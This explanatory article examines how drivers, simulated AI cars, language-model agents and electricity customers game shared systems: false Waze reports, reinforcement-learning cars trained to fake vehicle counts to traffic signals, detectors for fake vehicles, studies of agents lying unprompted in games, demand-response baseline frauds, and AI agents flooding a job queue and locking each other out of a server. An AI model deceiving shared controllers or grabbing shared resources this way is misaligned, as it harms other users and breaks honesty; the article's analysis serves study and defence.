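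Wang and colleagues had no data on real encounters between drivers, and they say their numbers would not exactly match Waze's. They told Waze about their findings but do not report that it adopted the defence. An update in April 2016 greatly reduced the location data the app sent, which mainly made it harder to track users.

This defence limits how many users one person can pretend to be, but a trusted user can still send false reports. It would not have stopped Connor, who was a real driver with a real phone. It might not have stopped Weckert either, because his friends' phones could have earned trust through ordinary use before he borrowed them.

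### Looking for travel times that don't fit

More recent research looks for false data in the traffic estimates, regardless of who sent it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) trains an attacker and a detector against each other in simulated road networks. The attacker raises the travel times shown to drivers, aiming to maximize the total time all drivers spend traveling. The detector sees only the altered times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, and a false alarm incurs a penalty. The two take turns learning the best response to each other's current strategy, with the aim of reaching a point where neither can gain by changing its own.

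False traffic data are hard to detect because they create real jams. Once enough drivers have left the main road to avoid a queue that doesn't exist, the side streets slow down, which can look much like the effect of a crash or a large public event.

In a simulation of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, the detector was 14 per cent better than the best alternative at limiting travel time, and in two artificial networks it was 4 and 34 per cent better. Even with the detector, the worst attack still increased travel time by about a third.

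Real attacks would probably do less damage than that, since the simulated attacker knew every vehicle's position and destination. But the simulation also assumed that one correct alarm stopped all the false data immediately. A real operator might have to ignore data from many honest users as well, or fall back on past averages until it found the source.

### The residents had a point

Connor was wrong to file false reports, because they misled strangers who relied on the map and, if they had worked, would have sent the cars past someone else's house. Waze could also argue that it only used public roads and that drivers benefit. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated from a simulation of Salt Lake City that Google Maps cut its users' travel time by 6.5 per cent on average.

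But that average counts only the app's users. The people on Connor's street had no say in the matter, yet they got the noise, the blocked road and the danger to their children. Even after the road repair ended, traffic on the street stayed three or four times higher than before. Navigation systems have caused trouble elsewhere too. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes a study that found 90 reported incidents between 2010 and 2023. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports a simulation of three cities in which the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads as more drivers used these services.

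Banning Connor did not remove his reason for lying. He had told the truth to everyone he could think of, and it had no effect. The app's routing did respond to crash reports, so a false one seemed the only message worth sending. An operator that only gets better at catching false reports will still have residents with a strong motive to find another way.

Making the app incentive-compatible for drivers would not stop residents from sending false reports to reduce traffic outside their homes. Yang, Lei and Zhu (2023), in *Strategic Information Attacks on Incentive-Compatible Navigational Recommendations in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, link incentive compatibility to an equilibrium in which no driver can save time by switching routes. These residents aren't choosing a route, so that equilibrium doesn't remove their reason to send false reports.

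A better approach than false reports is to give apps true information that makes their routes reflect the burden on residents. In Portland, Oregon, drivers avoiding construction flooded a street that the city had redesigned for bicycles. The city put up barrels to keep out through traffic, and the apps adjusted quickly. Brookhaven, Georgia, decided to restrict turns at key intersections after some residential streets gained 45,000 cars a day. An app that records these restrictions correctly will send drivers elsewhere.

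It also seems right for a city to make this decision, rather than whoever is most willing to file reports, because a city has to answer to the people on the next street too. The outcome may still be bad, as Gian-Luca Savino, one of the researchers behind the study of 90 incidents, warns that local fixes often just move the cars to another neighbourhood. His team suggests that apps could tell drivers how a route affects others and let them choose, but probably few people who are running late would pick the slower road.

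Some residents still have trouble getting navigation apps to act on true complaints. *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn* (Kast and Oldani, 2026) reports that the Michigan homeowner could not get the apps to stop in November 2026.

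## Simulated cars that learned to deceive traffic signals

The drivers and residents in the earlier cases thought up their own tricks. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) instead trained simulated cars to send false data to traffic signals. The cars cut their own travel time by about a sixth, while other traffic usually slowed down. Because the researchers designed the cars to deceive, the experiment is better evidence of how well lying works than of whether an AI agent would choose to lie.

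### Signals that get their data from cars

An adaptive traffic signal times its green lights according to current traffic instead of a fixed timetable. Most adaptive signals get their data from cameras or from sensors buried in the road. A newer kind relies on connected vehicles, which broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio about ten times a second. A roadside computer uses these messages to estimate how many cars are coming and when they will arrive, and divides up the green time accordingly. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system, I-SIG, which reduced delays in field experiments in the United States.

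The system is vulnerable because the cars report on themselves. A digital certificate can authenticate a car, but the car's owner may still be able to change the contents of its messages. Separate hardware in the signal cabinet limits the damage by enforcing minimum and maximum green times and preventing conflicting greens. False data can therefore make people wait, but it can't send crossing traffic into the intersection at the same time.

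Some adaptive traffic signals use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to prefer the actions that led to higher rewards. For example, if the reward is for shorter queues, training produces a rule for assigning green lights that tends to keep queues short.

### Thirty cars in Monaco

Qu, Tang and Ma used reinforcement learning to train both the traffic signals and the cars that deceived them. They first trained the signals to keep traffic moving in a simulation of Monaco's road network with 30 signalled intersections. They then put 493 vehicles on the roads and picked 30 at random to form a colluding group. As a colluder approached a signal, it could report itself as any number of vehicles from zero to ten. For this Sybil attack, the researchers assumed that one car could carry several valid certificates.

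Each colluder had data on the time, its next intersection, and the traffic and fellow colluders there. Its reward was higher the less the group had waited since the last decision. Other people's waiting did not affect the reward, and false reports carried no penalty.

The researchers compared the trained cars with cars that followed simple rules. They also trained a version in which the colluders learned separately and could not communicate. These are averages over five randomly chosen groups, in seconds:

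| What the 30 cars reported | Their trip | Their wait at signals | Other vehicles' trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 83.3 | 15.3 | 121.8 |
| Always five vehicles | 72.5 | 4.6 | 131.2 |
| A random number | 71.0 | 3.1 | 131.0 |
| Always ten vehicles | 69.8 | 2.0 | 134.6 |
| Learned separately | 69.6 | 1.7 | 130.0 |
| Learned together | 69.1 | 1.2 | 138.1 |

The first main finding is that coordinated deception worked better than individual deception. In all five groups, the cars that learned together had shorter trips than the cars that always claimed to be ten vehicles, but the difference was less than a second. Always claiming to be ten vehicles, which a driver can do without AI, already saved more than 13 of the 14 seconds.

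Learning helped more when the cars could only exaggerate a little. In one group, the researchers lowered the number of vehicles a car could claim to be from ten to two. Cars that always claimed to be two saved essentially no time, while the trained cars saved about four seconds. With a limit of five, the two approaches did equally well. Good timing seems to matter much less when the exaggeration is large.

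The colluders' gains were small compared with what everyone else lost:

30 colluders × 14.2 seconds saved = 426 seconds, or about seven minutes

463 others × 16.3 seconds lost = about 7,500 seconds, or a little over two hours

The others lost nearly 18 times what the colluders gained, close to the ratio in the earlier example of a driver with an emergency transmitter.

Results varied a lot around this average, however. The colluders saved between 10 and 19 seconds in every group, but the effect on other vehicles ranged from 28 seconds lost to almost four seconds gained. Honest drivers on the same road share the extra green time, and the signal control was presumably imperfect, so a lie could sometimes improve traffic by accident. Such improvements are not reliable, since other drivers lost time in four of the five groups.

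### What happens when everyone lies

The second main finding is that each colluder gained less as more vehicles joined. Each saved about 19 seconds with five colluders and about 14 with thirty, although the group's total saving rose from 95 seconds to 416.

The drop in this experiment probably occurred mainly because the cars that joined later had less waiting to avoid. If they had been honest, the first five colluders would have waited an average of 20 seconds at signals, and all thirty would have averaged 15. The colluders' actual average wait stayed below two seconds at every group size and showed no clear trend, which suggests that competition for the same green light between colluders on crossing roads explains little of the drop. Thirty cars were also only 6 per cent of the traffic, which may be too few for them to get in each other's way very often.

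The gain would still have to shrink eventually. In a hypothetical example, ten cars arrive together at a junction that lets one through every six seconds. Cars that claim to be urgent go first, and cars that make the same claim go in random order. If no car claims to be urgent, the average wait is 27 seconds.

| Cars claiming urgency | Their average wait | Everyone else's average wait | Claimants' saving compared with no claims |
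|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 30 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 42 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 9 | 24 seconds | 54 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 27 seconds | – | None |

When all ten cars claim to be urgent, the junction can't use the claims to decide which car goes first. It has to pick an order at random, as it did when no car claimed to be urgent.

In this example, switching from honesty to lying saves a driver 27 seconds on average, however many others are lying, so drivers would still have a reason to lie once many others did. When nine drivers lie, for instance, the one honest driver waits 54 seconds and could expect to wait 27 by lying too. The incentive stays the same unless making a claim costs something, as it would in an auction for green time.

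If none of the ten cars is really urgent, they are no worse off on average when they all lie than when they all tell the truth. But if one of them is an ambulance, it goes straight through only when no other car claims to be urgent. When they all do, the ambulance waits 27 seconds on average and could wait as long as 54.

### Selfish lies and sabotage

The colluders in Monaco delayed others as a side effect of trying to arrive sooner. Huang, Wong and colleagues studied an attacker who wanted to disrupt the signal and saved no time by doing so. They simulated I-SIG at one intersection for five hours, with the same traffic in every run. When the attacker invented one vehicle each time the signal scheduled its green lights, total delay rose by 19 per cent. When the attacker invented up to ten vehicles and used a different kind of false data, it rose by 23 per cent. The attacker had no access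 to the signal's control logic and had to infer it from the signal's public behaviour.

Huang and colleagues discussed two defences but tested neither. One was to add random variation to the signal's timing, which would make its logic harder to learn but slightly worsen its performance when nobody was attacking it. The other was to look for vehicles that moved in unusual ways.

Selfish lying can clearly cause substantial harm. The colluders in Monaco had no incentive to delay other vehicles, but they increased those vehicles' waiting time at signals by about 60 per cent. The road networks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with I-SIG.

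Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a real intersection in Cologne and let a single false reporter exaggerate the queue on one road by up to ten vehicles per lane. The average wait on that road fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.7, while on the other roads it rose from 3.2 seconds to 14.8. Someone who saw only these delays would probably take the lie for sabotage. The gain was tiny because cars on that road had been waiting only 2.2 seconds on average, so the lie could not have saved them more than that.

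Again, a crude lie was enough, since reporting the longest permitted queue every time did at least as much damage as a more sophisticated method that imitated the controller. Qu and colleagues suggested, among other things, updating a signal's control rule often, because colluders might need a year or more of real driving to learn how to exploit it. This result casts doubt on that suggestion, because a driver can claim to be ten vehicles every time without learning the rule.

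These results are not a good reason to go back to fixed timetables, because the learning signal in Cologne outperformed one even when it was deceived. With honest data, it kept the average wait to 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 for a fixed-time signal. When the false reporter could invent 20 vehicles per lane, the average rose to 27.2 seconds. A better timetable might narrow this gap, and more than one false reporter might close it.

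### Finding cars that don't exist

Anomaly detection means looking for data that don't fit the normal pattern. For vehicle data, this usually means checking whether a reported car moves as a real one would.

Płaczek and Bernas (2016), in *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks*, gave each reported vehicle a trust score and had the signal ignore any vehicle whose score fell to zero or below. A vehicle's score fell if it drove through a red light, stopped at a green one or moved at a speed that didn't suit the gap in front of it. Its score also fell if sensors on nearby cars failed to detect it. If one vehicle seemed to pass through another in the same lane, both scores fell, since either could be the fake one.

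In simulation, the full set of checks caught 90 per cent of the false data and accepted 96 per cent of the true data. Delays stayed within 1 per cent of their level without false data. However, the fake cars were fairly easy to spot, because they appeared at random places and moved at a constant speed. Ignoring real cars can also lengthen delays. In heavy traffic with few fakes, one combination of two checks caused longer delays than using no checks.

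Another approach uses past data to learn what normal driving looks like. In *A data-driven method for falsified vehicle trajectory identification by anomaly detection*, Huang, Feng and Liu (2021) grouped vehicles that moved in similar ways and treated the largest group as genuine. Their method detected more than 97 per cent of false vehicles in simulation, even when only a quarter of the real vehicles were connected.

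The method relies on most reported vehicles being real, an assumption that becomes less safe as the number of deceptive cars grows. If the 30 colluders in Monaco had each claimed to be ten vehicles, their reports would have made up 39 per cent of the reported traffic. With 50 such cars, the fake vehicles would have outnumbered the honest ones, and a method like this could have flagged the honest ones instead.

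Roadside cameras don't have this problem, because they show how many cars are actually there. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues compared vehicles' reports with what roadside sensors detected. Cameras typically cover about 100 metres of road, while messages can arrive from more than 300 metres away, so the researchers used models of normal driving to estimate the traffic beyond the cameras' range. They caught at least 95 per cent of attacks in simulation, with a false alarm rate of up to 7 per cent. That rate may be tolerable if the signal only ignores the suspicious data for a moment, but it would be much too high if a driver lost their certificate after every alarm.

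The method's last step reruns the signal's calculation without each suspicious vehicle to measure how much that vehicle affects total delay. This makes sense for catching sabotage, but it could miss a lie that helps the liar and leaves total delay about the same. Such lies are possible, since one of the five groups in Monaco made other traffic slightly faster.

Fake vehicles remain difficult to detect. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that each one can look plausible on its own, so a detector has to compare reports from several receivers with sensor readings and the amount of traffic on the road. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a machine-learning detector, includes a type of attack in which the fakes closely imitate the movements of real traffic. These are much harder to spot than fakes that move at a constant speed. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026),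 in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, note that real and fake vehicles can follow overlapping paths, which leads to false alarms, and that many detectors work poorly where there is little roadside equipment.

After a traffic signal detects false data, it still has to determine which vehicles get a green light. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reconstructs the likely traffic from the corrupted data and passes the result to the signal's usual controller. It reduced average travel time by 6.8 per cent in simulated attacks. The researchers also ran it for nine hours with physical roadside sensors and a commercial signal controller to test whether the equipment worked together, but they simulated the attacks separately. *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues,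 2022) had earlier tested false data and countermeasures over a real vehicle radio network, but with virtual traffic. It is still unknown how well any of these defences would work against drivers trying to cheat on a real street.

### Would an AI agent do this unprompted?

The simulated cars in Monaco decided only how many vehicles to claim to be. The researchers rewarded them for waiting less and did not penalise lying. Always claiming ten saved so much time that it is unsurprising that training led to exaggeration. The experiment shows that lying reduces waiting time under these conditions and that software can learn to do it.

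Qu and colleagues tested only one kind of controller and didn't model any downside for the colluders, such as the risk of a fine. Saleh and colleagues trained their signal with a different method in a different city and also found it vulnerable, so the weakness probably isn't limited to one controller. But neither experiment involved a general-purpose agent, which would usually have some training in how people expect it to behave and many honest ways to complete an errand.

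Language models behaved much better in Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra's *GameChat* (2025). Two simulated vehicles approached the same intersection, each with a language model that had been told only its own errand, such as a trip to hospital or to buy groceries. The models discussed whose errand was more urgent, and the vehicle with the more urgent one reached its destination first every time, compared with half the time by chance. The test favoured this result, because the instructions asked the models to work out who had priority, not to arrive as soon as possible. The scheme would also fail if the model on the grocery trip claimed to be carrying a patient.

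Language models deceive in some games without being told to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about a shared environment announced their next actions. When the agents had no permission to lie, 44 per cent of the announcements were false, and with permission, 65 per cent were. Some of these may have been changes of plan, since the researchers counted any announcement that didn't match the next action as a lie. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents bidding against each other also deceived by default, and that explicit permission made them lie more but didn't help them win.

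*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) describes a simplified New York in which some language-model agents learned over repeated rounds to talk others into taking routes with more billboards. Even with an incentive to mislead, the agents showed only limited strategic behaviour.

Of these experiments, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closest to testing a shared control system. Agents stated their preferences, and a fixed procedure matched them with partners. Under one procedure, the Boston mechanism, agents who misreported their preferences got better matches, and some of them made other agents worse off by doing so. Under another, misreporting often left agents with worse results, but some did it anyway. Designers therefore can't assume that an agent will be honest just because lying doesn't benefit it.

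## Electricity users paid for savings they had staged

Unlike the cars in Monaco, which misreported how many vehicles they were, some electricity customers have made money from a shared system with accurate meter readings. They used extra power while the grid operator was measuring their normal consumption, then went back to normal and collected payment for the difference.

### Paying customers to use less

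When power is scarce, a grid operator can call on more power plants or use demand response, which means paying customers to use less. Demand response is often cheaper than building plants and power lines that a region may need only a few days a year, as the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, explains. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, had 12,390 megawatts of demand response in 2022. That was about a tenth of its peak load, according to Utility Dive, a trade news site.

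The operator can measure what a customer uses, but not what the customer would have used without the payment. It has to estimate that second number, called the baseline, and usually does so from the customer's own recent consumption. It then pays for the gap:

payment = price × (baseline − actual use)

Suppose a grid operator pays factories $60 for each megawatt-hour they save relative to a measured baseline. One factory normally draws 10 megawatts (MW) and has an accurate baseline of 10 MW. If it cuts its use to 6 MW, it earns $60 × (10 − 6) = $240 an hour. A second factory of the same size runs every machine it owns while the operator measures its baseline, and gets a baseline of 14 MW. It then returns to its usual 10 MW and also earns $60 × (14 − 10) = $240 an hour, though it has done nothing to relieve the grid.

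To stage a saving, the factory has to buy extra electricity. If the measurement lasts five days, for 11 hours a day, the extra 4 MW costs $13,200 at the same price. The payments of $2,640 a day cover that cost in five days, and later payments are profit for as long as the baseline lasts.

The customer in this scheme passes authentication and authorisation with genuine credentials, and the meter readings are accurate. As with the 99 phones in Berlin, the system infers something false from real data.

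### Stadium lights on a day without a game

On September 24, 2010, PJM, the grid operator for Maryland and neighbouring states, declared an emergency that would begin two hours later. Witnesses then saw the lights come on at Camden Yards, the Baltimore Orioles' ballpark, although the team had no game there that day.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets in the United States, investigated Enerwise, the company that had enrolled the stadium. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains that one of PJM's permitted methods compared a customer's consumption during an emergency with its consumption in the two hours before. Extra use in those two hours, such as from the stadium's lights, made the drop look larger.

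Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in 2009 to turn on everything they could before such events. They understood this as the protocol for showing their "load profile", so they may not have thought they were cheating. That August, they switched on the stadium lights and air handlers, then powered them down 15 minutes before a test began.

The stadium lights don't seem to have earned anyone any money. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers around Baltimore beat their combined target by more than the staged amount. In 2010, PJM noticed the odd consumption before it settled the payments and made Enerwise use a different baseline method. Even by that method, the stadium had delivered the 4.3 MW it owed, so some of its reduction was real.

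The profit came from a pair of backup generators. Enerwise had promised PJM a reduction that depended on running both together, though it knew they could shut down when run that way. For the 2009 test, it sent an engineer to keep them running for the day. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the promise, the engineer's workaround and the instruction about the lights all broke the agency's rule against market manipulation. Enerwise neither admitted nor denied the violations, but agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, return $20,726 plus interest, and spend $500,000 on better metering and controls for customers.

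### Two paper mills in Maine

ISO New England, the region's grid operator, ran a programme in which large customers offered to cut their electricity use the next day. A new participant's baseline was its average draw from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over its first five business days. The baseline then changed a little each day, except when the operator had accepted the customer's offer for that day.

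Without that exception, a customer who saved power would have lowered its own baseline and earned less and less for the same effort. But it let a customer whose offers succeeded every day keep its first baseline indefinitely. The lowest offer the rules allowed was $50 per megawatt-hour, and the market price was nearly always higher, so an offer at $50 nearly always succeeded.

Rumford Paper Company had a generator that supplied nearly all of its mill's electricity. In July 2007 it turned the generator down during the measured hours and bought the missing power from the grid, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Rumford. Its draw from the grid rose from 5–10 MW to 30–45 MW. The mill expected the extra power to cost $120,000 and the payments to cover that within a week. It then ran the generator as usual and offered "reductions" nearly every working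 day for six months, without ever cutting its use in response. ISO New England paid about $3.34 million, of which $2.84 million went to Rumford and the rest to two intermediaries.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue did the same on a smaller scale. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) found that Lincoln turned down a generator by about 3 MW, which raised its draw from roughly 16 MW to 19 MW and cost it about $10,000. Its first day in the programme brought in $5,015. By February 2008, ISO New England had paid out $445,901, of which Lincoln received $379,016, nearly 38 times the cost of the staging.

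All of New England's electricity users covered these payments through their bills. About 14 million people lived in the region, so Rumford's scheme cost each of them less than 25 cents, too little to notice on a bill. The operator's market monitoring unit noticed the scheme and referred it to FERC, which opened an investigation within months.

FERC also pursued Competitive Energy Services, the consultancy that had proposed the plan to Rumford, and its managing partner, Richard Silkman. FERC announced large penalties in 2013, but the final ones were much smaller. The table draws on *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013), from the law firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report; FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020*; and the orders for the two mills. It leaves out the programme money that FERC told the companies to return.

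| | Received from the programme | Penalty announced in 2013 | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $2,836,419 | $10,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Lincoln | $379,016 | $5,000,000 | A claim in bankruptcy |
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7,500,000 | $708,159 |
| Richard Silkman | None listed | $1,250,000 | $600,000 |

Both mills went bankrupt, which explains most of the difference between their cases. Rumford returned what it had received and paid another $200,000. Lincoln refused to pay, FERC sued, and the company entered bankruptcy before any court had decided whether its conduct was fraud. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) left the bankruptcy court to decide how much of the money Lincoln would pay. Both mills accepted the facts in their settlements but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

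### What the mills said

Lincoln did not dispute that it had turned its generator down. It argued that no rule governed how it ran a generator during the baseline days or defined "normal" operation. It also said it had hidden nothing, since ISO New England and Constellation, the company through which it had enrolled, could both see its meter data and neither had told it that the baseline was wrong. Lincoln called the generator unreliable and argued that it was therefore reasonable to measure the mill without it. Lincoln also thought it deserved payment for the demand the generator was already sparing the grid.

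Some of this is persuasive. The programme's manual said that owners of on-site generators could take part, but Constellation emailed Lincoln in November 2007 that such generators were not eligible. ISO New England itself had told FERC that baseline methods were complex. A small firm outside the energy business could well have been unsure what the rules required.

But confusion doesn't explain what Lincoln did. It turned the generator down shortly before 7 a.m. and back up just after 6 p.m. If the mill had distrusted the generator, it would presumably have kept it turned down at night too. The generator's power was cheaper than the grid's, so Lincoln spent $10,000 for no reason except to raise its baseline. It also checked with Constellation, in two different months, that successful offers would freeze the baseline.

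Lincoln's stronger argument was that it had earned about $155,000 of the payments, which by its calculation were for reductions larger than the 3 MW it had staged. FERC's staff replied that Lincoln had never intended to provide any reduction, and FERC ordered it to return its full share.

Rumford instead argued that its senior managers had repeatedly asked the consultants whether the plan was legitimate, and that the consultants had assured them it was. This makes the managers look less cynical, but they still knew that the mill would be paid for reductions while running much as it always had. That should have strongly suggested to them that the plan was not legitimate.

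### How a permitted act can be manipulation

A violation of FERC's anti-manipulation rule has three elements. Someone uses a fraudulent scheme, makes a material misrepresentation or does something else that works as a fraud. They act intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Their conduct is connected with a purchase, sale or transmission of electricity that FERC regulates. Fraud here includes any action taken "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market".

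Purpose therefore matters as much as the act. Two mills could have identical meter readings during their baseline week, one because its generator broke down and the other because a manager turned its generator off to get a higher baseline. The operator would apply the published formula and get the same baseline for both. Only the second mill would have committed fraud so far, although neither would have broken a rule about generators.

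The first mill would also be misleading the operator if it later repaired the generator and kept collecting money for "reductions" it knew it wasn't making. FERC treated the Maine mills' daily offers as false statements in their own right, because with each offer the mills told the operator they were ready to cut their use.

Lincoln argued it could not have committed fraud without breaking a specific rule. FERC rejected this and said it "need not imagine and specifically proscribe in advance every example of fraudulent behavior". FERC also did not accept that a weakness in the programme, such as the low minimum offer, excused the people who exploited it.

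The drawback of this approach is that a company may not learn how the regulator views its motives until years later. Lincoln found out in 2013 about something it had done in 2007. The requirement of intent or recklessness gives an honestly confused company some protection. On the whole, FERC has the better argument, at least about Lincoln, since the mill could have stayed out of trouble by running its generator as it normally did. A rule that permitted everything it didn't mention would also give companies a financial reason to look for gaps, and any baseline formula will have some.

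### More recent cases

In January 2024 FERC approved a much larger settlement with Linde, which operates a plant in Indiana that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. MISO calculated the plant's baseline from certain days in the previous 45, normally leaving out days when MISO had accepted an offer. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. Linde ran the plant hard for about a week, then at a lower level for about six weeks, and was paid for the difference.

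Linde's early conduct is easier to defend than the mills'. It had production targets to meet, and its consumption really was lower during the paid weeks. But it planned each day's consumption before making an offer in the morning and did not change the plan when MISO accepted the offer in the afternoon, so MISO paid for a response it didn't get. Linde's conduct from 2020 is hard to defend, because it ran some equipment only to use more electricity and vented the gases it produced into the air.

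FERC's staff concluded that Linde had broken MISO's rules, which require a seller to change its output when the operator accepts an offer, but they did not call this fraud. Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty. The local utility, which had handled Linde's offers, agreed to return $7.7 million. Neither company admitted or denied a violation.

In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and affiliated companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million plus interest, according to FERC's list of enforcement actions. They had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that FERC found did not reduce energy use. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026) reports that the company disputed the allegations and FERC's authority, and that FERC rejected its defences.

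A federal court held in November 2025 that FERC can't collect the money until the government obtains a new trial before a jury, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Enforcement* explains.

Some frauds in these programmes are much simpler. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) found that a company called Ketchup Caddy had registered customers with MISO without their knowledge or consent. That is closer to impersonation, and an operator could catch it by asking the customers.

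### Making a baseline harder to inflate

As a quick first remedy, ISO New England tied the minimum offer to fuel prices in February 2008, which raised it from $50 to $121. Offers were then accepted less often, so baselines changed more often. Rumford stopped making offers, and Lincoln never had another one accepted. The higher minimum also hurt honest customers who could save power cheaply. A factory willing to cut its use for $80 could no longer sell that reduction when the market price was $100.

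A longer measurement window seems an obvious improvement, but Linde's case shows that length alone isn't enough. MISO looked back 45 days, and a week of high consumption still sufficed because the paid days didn't count. Suppose instead that every day counted, and that the baseline was a plain average of the last 45. A factory that wasted 45 megawatt-hours on one day would raise its baseline by one megawatt-hour on each of the next 45 days:

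extra electricity bought: 45 megawatt-hours

extra reduction credited: 45 × 1 = 45 megawatt-hours at most

The factory would profit only if the operator paid more for a saving than the factory paid for electricity. But a factory that really saved 45 megawatt-hours on one day would also lose up to 45 megawatt-hours of credit over the next 45 days. An operator using this kind of average has to leave out the paid days to be fair to customers who save often, but count them to make staging unprofitable, so it can't fully achieve both.

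Randomising the window makes staging more expensive. If the operator secretly draws five of the last 30 unpaid days, a factory that inflates its consumption on five of them raises its baseline by only a sixth as much, on average, as it would if it knew which days counted. To get the full effect, it would have to waste power on all 30. But an honest factory could be underpaid by chance, because its baseline would be too low if it had closed for repairs on two of the chosen days.

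Control groups remove the customer's own history from the calculation. The operator asks one randomly chosen group of households to save power and compares it with a similar group that it did not ask. If the comparison group uses 2 kilowatts per household and the other uses 1.6, the saving is 0.4 kilowatts per household. A household can't raise that number by using extra power the week before. But households in the comparison group can't earn anything that day. The operator can also tell little about any one home from the average, so a family that saved a lot may get the same as neighbours who did nothing. The operator would struggle to find a comparison group for a paper mill with its own large generator.

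Another option is to make customers buy their baseline in advance. A factory that expects to use 10 MW pays for 10 MW and can sell back whatever it doesn't use at the market price. If it claims to need 14 MW, it has to buy the extra 4 MW too, which cost $240 an hour at $60 per megawatt-hour. Selling them back brings in the same $240 if the price hasn't changed, more if a shortage has pushed it up, and less if it has fallen, so the factory puts its own money at risk by exaggerating. Lincoln, by contrast, bought its extra 3 MW for 55 hours and collected payments for six months.

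This is probably the cleanest solution in principle, since the operator no longer has to guess what anyone would have used. But customers now have to predict their own use. An honest factory that buys 10 MW and then gets a rush order has to buy the extra power at the market price, which may be very high in the hours when the operator needs savings. Large companies can employ someone to manage that risk, but most households and small firms can't.

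### Penalties and tests

FERC can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. Whether that deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. If Rumford had estimated that chance at one in four, the scheme would have looked profitable unless it expected to pay more than four times its $2.84 million gain, or about $11.3 million, if caught. The $12.8 million in the settlement exceeded that amount, but Rumford actually had to pay only $3.04 million.

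Operators can also penalise customers who fail to deliver promised savings, without having to prove a motive. FERC approved tougher penalties of this kind for MISO in October 2026. They are easier to enforce than a rule against fraud, but an honest customer whose equipment fails may also have to pay. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources* that two FERC commissioners urged MISO and others to watch whether the rules drive out customers who perform well.

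A year earlier, FERC had accepted stricter rules on when MISO's customers must take a real test to prove they can cut their use, according to Troutman Energy Report. Honest businesses may have to stop work to pass a test. Test results can also be misleading, as when the engineer at Camden Yards kept two unreliable generators running for one afternoon.

The most drastic remedy is to close the market. PJM and MISO have both decided to stop accepting energy-efficiency projects in the auctions where American Efficient made its money, according to Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See*. American Efficient accounted for more than 70 per cent of PJM's energy-efficiency market, and PJM's decision also excludes the companies that supplied the rest.

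## AI agents competing for one job queue and one server

In two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents disrupted a shared computer system although nobody had told them to harm anyone. Some sent so many requests to a job queue that hardly any succeeded. Others had conflicting instructions for the same software and locked each other out of the server it ran on.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

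A job queue holds work that is waiting for a computer, which accepts new jobs as it finishes old ones. Polling means repeatedly checking whether the system can take a job yet.

Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system that could handle only a limited amount of traffic at once. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

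No agent had to lie or break in to cause this. They simply made permitted requests to excess.

Anthropic describes the experiment in three sentences and doesn't give the number of agents or the length of the run. One program polling 30 times a second would need about 22 hours to make 2.4 million requests, so there were probably many programs, a long run or both. More importantly, Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had polled less. If it could have accepted thousands, the agents lost most of the capacity they were competing for by polling so much, but if the limit was 117 anyway, the polling did little harm beyond wasting requests. Anthropic may also have picked this run because it was extreme.

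### How sensible agents jam a queue

Suppose ten agents are waiting for slots on a computer. Slots open at unpredictable moments, and the first agent to ask after one opens gets it. Each agent's share of the slots is then roughly its share of the requests.

| One agent's requests per second | Requests per second from each of the other nine | That agent's share of the slots | Total requests per second |
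|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | 77% | 39 |
| 30 | 30 | 10% | 300 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.4% | 271 |

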